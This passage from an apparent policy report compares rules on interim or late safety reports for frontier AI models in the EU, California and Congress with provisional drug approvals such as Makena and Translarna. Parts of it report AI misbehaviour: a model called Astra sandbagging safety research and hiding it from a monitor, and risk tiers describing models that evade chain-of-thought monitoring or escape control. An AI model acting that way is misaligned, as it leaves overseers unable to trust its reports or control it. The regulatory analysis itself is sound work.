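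The industry's objection is strongest against routine updates on an unchanged model, and the final text largely drops those. The objection is much weaker against the first report, because a developer has to run the tests and justify its decision anyway, and the Code lets it refer to documents it has already given the Office.

### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The AI Act legally requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the models' risks, whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

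The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to the page, xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

A developer that does not sign the Code has to report its measures to the Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and access, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can leave the Code at any time, which would free them from the 15-day limit but not from the Act.

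The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, access models to test them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

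The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It emerged in October that the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

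By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. A developer should already have covered such a change under Measure 7.5, even in an interim report. The question may mean that the Office had not received enough detail, or only that it wanted to check what it had.

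No developer appears to have disclosed using an interim report. A developer could have used one without outsiders knowing, because neither the developer nor the Office has to announce it. The Code requires a public summary of a Model Report only in some cases, and it sets no date for publishing one. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asked for future versions to specify when these summaries are due and what they should contain.

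The Office may struggle to use the reports it does receive. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit. With so few people, the Office may at first find a concise statement of the developer's reasons on release day more useful than hundreds of pages of results, and a three-week wait for the rest may do little harm. The wait matters more when a model is close to a threshold, because the Office then needs the results to judge whether the developer's safety margin is wide enough.

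Developers also choose the standards they apply, so reading the results will not settle everything. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are choices. Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

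Without new legislation, the Office could make the interim rule easier to check by publishing the name of each model whose full report is outstanding, along with the report's due date. This would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether developers with frequent releases were relying on interim reports for much of the year.

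## United States: reports due on release day, and proposals for approval before release

A California law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, whereas the EU's Code lets a developer deliver part of its report up to 15 business days late. But SB 53 largely leaves each developer to decide which tests must be done before release, and no official has to approve the result. Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government power to block a dangerous model, and one of them would prohibit any release without approval.

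### What SB 53 requires, and when

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of the law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law deals only with catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

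The definition is narrower than most people would expect. If a person used a model to attack a power grid, directing it at every step, the attack would not obviously fit any of the three, though OpenAI's own policies cover that danger.

A large developer has four main duties under the law.

| Duty | Who gets the information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
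| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | The public | Before deployment or at the same time |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents | The same office; another suitable authority in an emergency | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

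The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law requires the company to follow the rules it chooses.

Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish a report by release day, but it only has to include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue would not have to tell the public anything about catastrophic risk.

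Only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and far less for the leading ones. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of worldwide turnover.

### No interim report, but no fixed list of tests

Under SB 53, the transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A large developer must summarise in it its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not provide for an interim report or for an extension when a developer is acting in good faith.

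However, the developer only has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If the framework requires a biology test before release and the developer skips it, the developer has broken the law. If the framework allows the test to come later, the developer can apparently release the model on time with a report that omits the test. The EU's Code is better for safety on this point because it lets developers submit the evidence late but still requires them to run the tests before release.

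SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, which is the closest the law comes to a grace period. A developer could relax a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 2 June and publish the change at the end of the month. Until then, the public would judge the release by a rule that no longer applied. California could close this gap by requiring developers to publish a change before any release that relies on it.

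The law deals better with the labels that Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A release counts as deployment if it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever the developer calls it. A limited preview for customers therefore counts, and the report is due when the preview begins. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt, so outside testers can have it early. A company might claim this exemption for an "experimental" version, but the claim would be hard to defend for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users.

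GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out after the law took effect, is a harder case because it probably shares its underlying model with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It needed its own report only if it was a new model or a substantial modification of an old one. Each large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so OpenAI had considerable freedom to decide this itself.

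SB 53 also does little about problems that a developer discovers after release. It doesn't generally require the developer to update a transparency report while the model stays the same. The developer must report a critical safety incident, but most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's discovery in November that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it would probably not qualify.

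### What the state learns about internal use

Internal use is not deployment under SB 53, so it does not require a public report. The quarterly summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The office has no power under SB 53 to stop the use of a model.

The four weeks between OpenAI's announcement of its doubts about Astra and the model's release could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. If OpenAI had not announced its doubts, California might have learned of them only from the system card. The duty to submit summaries also covers only "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that had not assessed a model would have nothing to summarise, unless its framework required the assessment.

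The law's protection for whistleblowers may do more to expose missing tests, because the people who were supposed to run a test know whether it took place. The law bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the closest equivalents in other states. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws rely mainly on disclosure rather than an official's permission.

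On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations for baseline safety standards that the state would set, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law, but such standards could fill the main gap in SB 53 by listing tests that every developer must finish before release.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that this rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protections against the model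 itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

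Even if OpenAI is right that the wording is ambiguous, this is a weak defence, because the company wrote the rule and could have clarified it before it had a model to release. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and it might accept OpenAI's reading.

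OpenAI's interpretation also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

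This is the strongest part of the complaint. Failing to show an ability doesn't rule it out, especially when the tests are only proxies. OpenAI would have needed either better evidence about autonomy or the extra safeguards under the standard it used for Astra six months later.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also summarises its framework under the EU Code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes risk tiers from one to three for most of them.

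In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations of the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it objected that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It was particularly concerned about loss of control, which the older Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

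The framework's wording only partly supports the complaint. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Fortune's article also says OpenAI committed to different safeguards at each tier, but the framework's tables contain only capability descriptions and examples.

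The missing labels make little difference for cyberattacks and weapons. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. Tier 2 for weapons similarly corresponds to the "High" rating for biology.

The complaint is much stronger for loss of control, which has no such substitute. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also promises to document the results in the report that SB 53 requires, and the law requires a public summary of those results. If OpenAI gave Astra a tier for loss of control, the tier looks like a result that belongs in the summary. If it did not, it should explain why assigning one was not appropriate or practicable.

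On OpenAI's scale, a Tier 2 model can, among other things, evade monitoring of its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring the model and its reasoning cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control, and the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor, which suggests that it had at least part of the stealth described in Tier 2. The system card reported this ability and several tests of unauthorised behaviour, but it did not tell readers how serious OpenAI thought the overall risk was on that scale.

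OpenAI's reply does not resolve this. Tests under the Preparedness Framework can provide evidence for both documents, but OpenAI named the newer document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by including a short table in each system card that gave the tier for each risk, or the reason for not assigning one.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a public enforcement action by early December 2026. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. If the September complaint succeeded and each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

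The outcome matters beyond OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. If "where appropriate and practicable" is enough to excuse a missing assessment, other developers will probably add the phrase to their frameworks.

### Federal pressure without a licensing law

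The federal government has become involved in AI model releases without waiting for Congress. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

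In June and July the government reportedly got OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict access to GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June and in full in July, which fits that account but doesn't confirm it, because companies often stage releases voluntarily and OpenAI also released Astra in stages in September. Congress had not created a licensing system for AI models, so any restriction must have depended on the companies' cooperation or on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

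By December this involvement had become more regular. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Informal pressure can work quickly, which is useful when a model has just shown an unexpected ability. But a company that privately agrees to hold back a model does not have to publish the conditions or say when they end. If it does not, customers cannot tell whether the model's assessment is unfinished or the government has some other objection. A company that disagrees may also have no decision to challenge in court.

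### The three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues. All would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on whether a model may operate while its evaluation is pending.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Release before the evaluation is finished | Internal use before the evaluation is finished |
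|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Apparently allowed, unless the government blocks the model | Apparently allowed, unless the government intervenes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Not allowed; release requires approval | Apparently allowed, because the approval rule concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Not allowed; testing comes first | Not allowed; testing comes first here too |

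The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks covering decisions about internal and external deployment, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

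The original bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised version drops the limits on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could probably release a model while an evaluation was still running, and the government would then have to find a reason to stop it.

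Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It has the clearest answer for public releases, which would have to wait for approval. But a developer could have thousands of staff and automated systems using the model in the meantime. A few months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation.

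Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally or released it, and the model would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, said companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

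The final bill will need to say how testing before internal use would work, since developers have to run a model to test it and they test unfinished versions throughout training. A sensible rule would let a small team run the model in a sealed-off environment and require the evaluation before the company gave it to other staff or connected it to important systems.

The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months from June to November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more before the testing rules applied.

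In the meantime, a developer's position would depend on how well the emergency power worked. Jacobs describes it as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A model with missing tests may not qualify, because the government would lack the results that might show the danger. The proposal would be stronger if the Secretary could also restrict a model temporarily because its developer had not finished a required test.

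Some advocates want any federal law to cover internal use. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". They argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. Consistent with this, the public has mostly learned about internal models when a company chose to describe them.

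Developers are also trying to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were.

### The case against prior approval

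The most practical objection to requiring approval before release is the evaluator's limited capacity. The federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an annual budget of $15 million in June 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year. A team that took 20 business days per evaluation, the example period in the EU's Code, could finish about 12 a year. Anthropic alone released at least five models between June and November 2026. CAISI could hire more teams, but good testers are scarce and AI companies can pay them more.

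The rule for late evaluations therefore matters as much as the duty to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that requires federal evaluation before release but lets the developer release the model if the deadline passes. It concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate models on time. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, a staff shortage would instead delay every model, including harmless ones. Congress could reduce both problems by allowing the release of low-risk models after a fixed period and keeping the hold on any model close to a dangerous threshold.

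The institute also thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two, if Congress funds it.

Another objection is that an approval rule would have made defenders wait for Astra's strongest cyber abilities while attackers could use open models from other countries, which an American rule could not recall. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders early access, as OpenAI did, but a weaker reason to allow general release, because attackers would get the new model too.

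Some critics worry about the government's motives. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* compares federal testing to an existing tool in China's AI governance system and calls the American policy a "course correction made under pressure". The comparison alone proves little, since democracies also require approval for medicines and aircraft. But an official who can withhold approval could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to demand unrelated concessions. Written criteria, deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but the government can apply informal pressure without any of these safeguards.

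CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried that overregulation would discourage AI development. Approval rules may also protect the leading developers from competition, because a large company can more easily afford to keep a finished model off the market for two months than a small one can. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would help, but it wouldn't help a small company that suddenly built one.

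Requiring approval only for release could also make internal use more attractive. A developer waiting for permission could still use the model to write software or build the next model, while outsiders had only older ones. If the most serious accidents are likely to begin during internal use, delaying the public release would do little to prevent them. This objection applies less to the SAFE AI Act, which would also require testing before internal use.

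## Medicines approved before the confirming trial

The bills before Congress would create a regulator with the power to keep an AI model off the market. Drug regulators have long had that power over medicines. In the United States and the EU, they can also grant provisional approval before the company has provided confirmatory evidence. This lets very ill people get promising drugs years earlier. But some drugs have stayed on sale for a decade or more without proof that they work, partly because selling a drug makes the remaining trial harder to run and partly because withdrawing a drug is slow.

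### Accelerated approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, created accelerated approval in 1992, and Congress wrote it into law five years later. The FDA described how it works in 2022, while arguing for the withdrawal of a drug called Makena:

1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and generally offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, if there are any.
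2. The company shows that the drug affects a substitute measure, something doctors can observe sooner than the benefit itself. The FDA has to consider the measure "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and the company starts selling it.
4. The company completes a confirmatory trial, which usually measures the benefit directly, such as whether patients live longer or feel better.
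5. If the trial confirms the benefit, the drug can keep its place on the market as an ordinary approved medicine. If it does not, the FDA may withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual.

The FDA relaxes only its standard for what the company has to measure. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug affects the substitute measure, and the drug must still be safe enough for its intended use.

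To withdraw an approval, the FDA's drug centre notifies the company, which has 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. A committee of outside experts gives advice at the hearing, and the agency then makes a final decision. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the version of this procedure that applied to Makena. That version set deadlines for the company but apparently none for the FDA.

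### Conditional authorisation in the EU

The EU's equivalent is the conditional marketing authorisation, governed by *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006*. It covers medicines for seriously debilitating, life-threatening or rare diseases, and for public health emergencies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the medicine, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise it. EMA's committee must find that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the existing evidence, that it fills an unmet need, and that having it immediately is worth the risk of incomplete data. The committee must also find that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data.

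The authorisation lists the studies the company still has to complete, called specific obligations, and gives a timeframe for them. EMA publishes the list. The patient leaflet must state clearly that the authorisation is conditional, and the information for doctors must include the authorisation's renewal date.

A conditional authorisation lasts one year. At least six months before it expires, the company applies for renewal and sends an interim report on its progress. EMA's committee has 90 days to publish an opinion, in which it can recommend changing the obligations or their deadlines.

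An American accelerated approval therefore continues until the FDA ends it, while a European one lapses unless the Commission renews it. In practice the difference is smaller, because the European authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending. The EU has adopted a new medicines law, which comes into force on 23 December 2026 according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2028 as the year the law starts to apply.

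### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. It was meant to prevent another premature birth (one before 37 weeks) and so protect babies from death or serious illness.

The evidence for approving Makena came from one trial of 463 women, which ran from 1999 to 2002. Of the women who received the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected 37% of untreated women to give birth that early. Makena may have looked effective because the placebo group did unusually badly. The trial was also not designed to test whether the drug made babies healthier.

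The original company applied for approval of Makena in 2006. The FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring babies' health. By the company's third submission, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born only a few weeks early were at higher risk than those born at term, so the FDA accepted birth before 37 weeks as a measure. It approved Makena on 3 February 2011, on condition that the company complete a second trial.

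That trial had begun in 2009 and eventually enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries, and it found no benefit. Among babies whose mothers took Makena, 5.4% died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. Of the women taking the drug, 23% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 22% of the others.

Makena's effect on the substitute measure disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment with more people. A second trial before approval would probably have prevented the mistake, but a better measure in the first trial might not have, even though people often cite the drug as a warning about substitute measures.

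The FDA withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023, just over 12 years after approving it.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The company finishes the second trial and announces the results | 3 February 2011 to 8 March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| FDA staff consider the results and propose withdrawal | 8 March 2019 to 5 October 2020 | 1 year 7 months |
| The FDA decides to grant a hearing | 5 October 2020 to 18 August 2021 | 10 months |
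| Both sides and the hearing officer prepare | 18 August 2021 to 17 October 2022 | 1 year 2 months |
| The FDA holds the hearing and reaches a final decision | 17 October 2022 to 6 April 2023 | Nearly 6 months |

The approval helped to slow the trial. A woman who could get Makena from her doctor had little reason to join a trial that might give her a placebo. The FDA had expected this and asked for at least 10% of the participants to come from the United States and Canada before the trial expanded to Europe. After the approval, American women became harder to recruit, and the company relied on other countries. Russia and Ukraine supplied 61% of the participants. Most of the Americans in the trial had joined before the FDA approved the drug.

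The next four years are harder to excuse, because everyone knew the trial's results. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but only 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug, according to Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. That close vote may partly explain why the drug centre took almost a year to propose the withdrawal. The company requested a hearing nine days later, but the FDA took ten months to grant one. Witten, the FDA official who chaired the hearing, spent the following year settling disputes over documents, choosing experts and drafting questions for them.

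Covis, which by then owned Makena, agreed that the second trial had not verified the benefit. It argued that the women in that trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and it wanted to keep the drug on sale for high-risk women while it ran a third trial. FDA staff looked for a group of women who had benefited in both trials and found none. They also thought a new placebo trial would not be feasible in the United States while Makena was on sale, and would take about ten years.

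After the hearing, Covis offered to withdraw the drug but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, Citeline reported in *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused to wait, according to BioPharma Dive. The final order, which the FDA (2023) announced in a notice, also covered eight generic copies that the agency had approved while the original drug was still on provisional approval.

Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear, so the system had depended on companies giving in.

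### Translarna: renewal in the EU

Translarna treats some boys and men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare, fatal genetic disease that gradually destroys muscle. The Commission granted it a conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014 and required the company, PTC Therapeutics, to run new studies.

EMA's *Translarna* explains that the first of these failed, but its results suggested that the drug might help patients whose walking was already getting worse. In 2016 EMA's committee asked for another study focusing on these patients. It enrolled 360 people, 185 of them with declining walking ability. After about 18 months, those in this group who took Translarna walked 82 metres less in six minutes than at the start, compared with 90 metres less for those on placebo. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

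EMA's committee recommended against renewing Translarna's authorisation in September 2023, and again in January 2024 after the company asked it to reconsider. In May, the Commission sent the opinion back and asked whether additional data from everyday use might change it. A court ruling had also led EMA to convene a new group of neurology experts and repeat part of the assessment, according to EMA's June 2024 announcement. The committee recommended against renewal in June and again in October. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's page for the medicine. Translarna had been on sale for almost 10 years and 8 months, including 18 months after the first negative opinion.

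In *CHMP Maintains Negative Opinion on Translarna™ Reexamination* (2024), PTC Therapeutics objected that EMA had relied on one group of patients in one study instead of all the evidence. This is a weak objection to the choice of group, because EMA had picked the patients it thought most likely to benefit. The company did have other evidence from a comparison of two patient registries, in which some patients who took Translarna seemed to keep the ability to walk for longer. But the registries covered different people and different years, so EMA could not tell whether the drug was responsible.

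European regulators could reconsider the approval at each annual renewal, but they left it in place after the first failed study. When they did decide to end it, the process took 18 months from the first formal step to the last, compared with 30 months for Makena, though two cases can't establish that the European system is faster in general. The cases do suggest that an expiry date achieves little if the company can keep selling while it contests the decision.

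Withdrawal also applies only within the limits of the regulator's authority. PTC Therapeutics (2025) said the Commission had indicated that individual EU countries could still make the drug available, and the patient group Duchenne UK reported that it remained approved for use in Britain's National Health Service.

### How often confirming trials are late

Makena and Translarna are well known because they went badly. The most useful overall count is in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a September 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021 and uses the agency's public database to identify trials that were unfinished as of May 2022.

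Trials were still incomplete for 104 approvals, and 35 of these had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials more than five years late, one of them by nearly 12 years. Withdrawals had recently become much more common. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all the approvals, and half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021.

The 35 late trials are about 13% of all 278 approvals. The common summary of this report, "one-third of trials are late", applies only to approvals with unfinished trials. The 13% figure, however, understates the delays because it leaves out trials that finished late. The count also depends on the dates that companies agreed with the FDA. A trial with an agreed ten-year schedule would still count as on time after nine years, even though patients would have waited nine years without an answer.

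From 2018 to 2021, the government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs involved in these late approvals. Some of the drugs may work well, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but companies can earn a lot before they have to confirm that a drug works. AJMC (2025) noted that some drugs sold at full price while their trials were delayed, then left the market when the trials failed.

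Companies sometimes have good reasons for finishing confirming trials late. Medical Economics reported that the inspector general gave two common reasons. Standard treatment improves, which can make a planned comparison out of date, or the drug changes owners. Makena's approval had passed through five companies by 2021.

Trials of cancer drugs tend to be quicker. According to the FDA, quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet, confirmatory trials that verified a cancer drug's benefit took a median of 3.1 years. The agency considered two to four years after approval a suitable deadline. The median leaves out trials that failed or never finished, so the wait for a typical new drug may be longer. None of these figures on delay measures how many drugs eventually helped patients live longer or better, since even a late trial may confirm that a drug is excellent.

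In January 2025 the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) followed up with a closer look at 24 drugs and raised concerns about how the FDA had approved three of them. The FDA approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers, and for two it considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs have since left the market, and the trial for the third is delayed. According to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), the investigators found no systemic problems. The FDA agreed to keep better records but refused to define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval.

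Three drugs are too few to prove much, but they resemble Makena, which the FDA approved after its advisers rejected the substitute measure. When its experts disagree, a regulator should probably ask for more evidence before approval or set a shorter deadline for the confirming trial.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which gave the FDA more authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies now have to report their progress every six months, and the law clarifies the procedure for withdrawing an approval, according to an HCPLive article on research by Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome. The researchers had studied the timing of trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 and concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

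FDA cancer officials had already been urging companies to begin the confirmatory trial before approval, CenterWatch reported in *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

The reform did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had proposed withdrawing the drug before the law passed. Its best-known provision, on having the confirming trial under way before approval, would have made little difference, because Makena's second trial had already been running for more than a year when the FDA approved the drug. The trial took another eight years to finish. Requiring the company to finish recruiting first would have helped more, but it would have delayed the approval. Reports every six months might have drawn attention to the slow recruitment, but they could not have made American women more willing to accept a placebo.

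The FDA spent two and a half years on the old withdrawal procedure, so a faster one could have saved far more time. The agency has used the new, faster procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The company still appealed, and the FDA asked the head of a separate centre to decide, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal*.

The reform also leaves a company free to sell the drug at full price while the trial is running. A late trial may now attract the regulator's attention sooner, but the company still earns revenue from the drug during the delay. RAPS reported that Deshmukh and colleagues thought it important to monitor whether the changes reduced delays or whether the FDA needed more authority.

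### The patients' case and the reply

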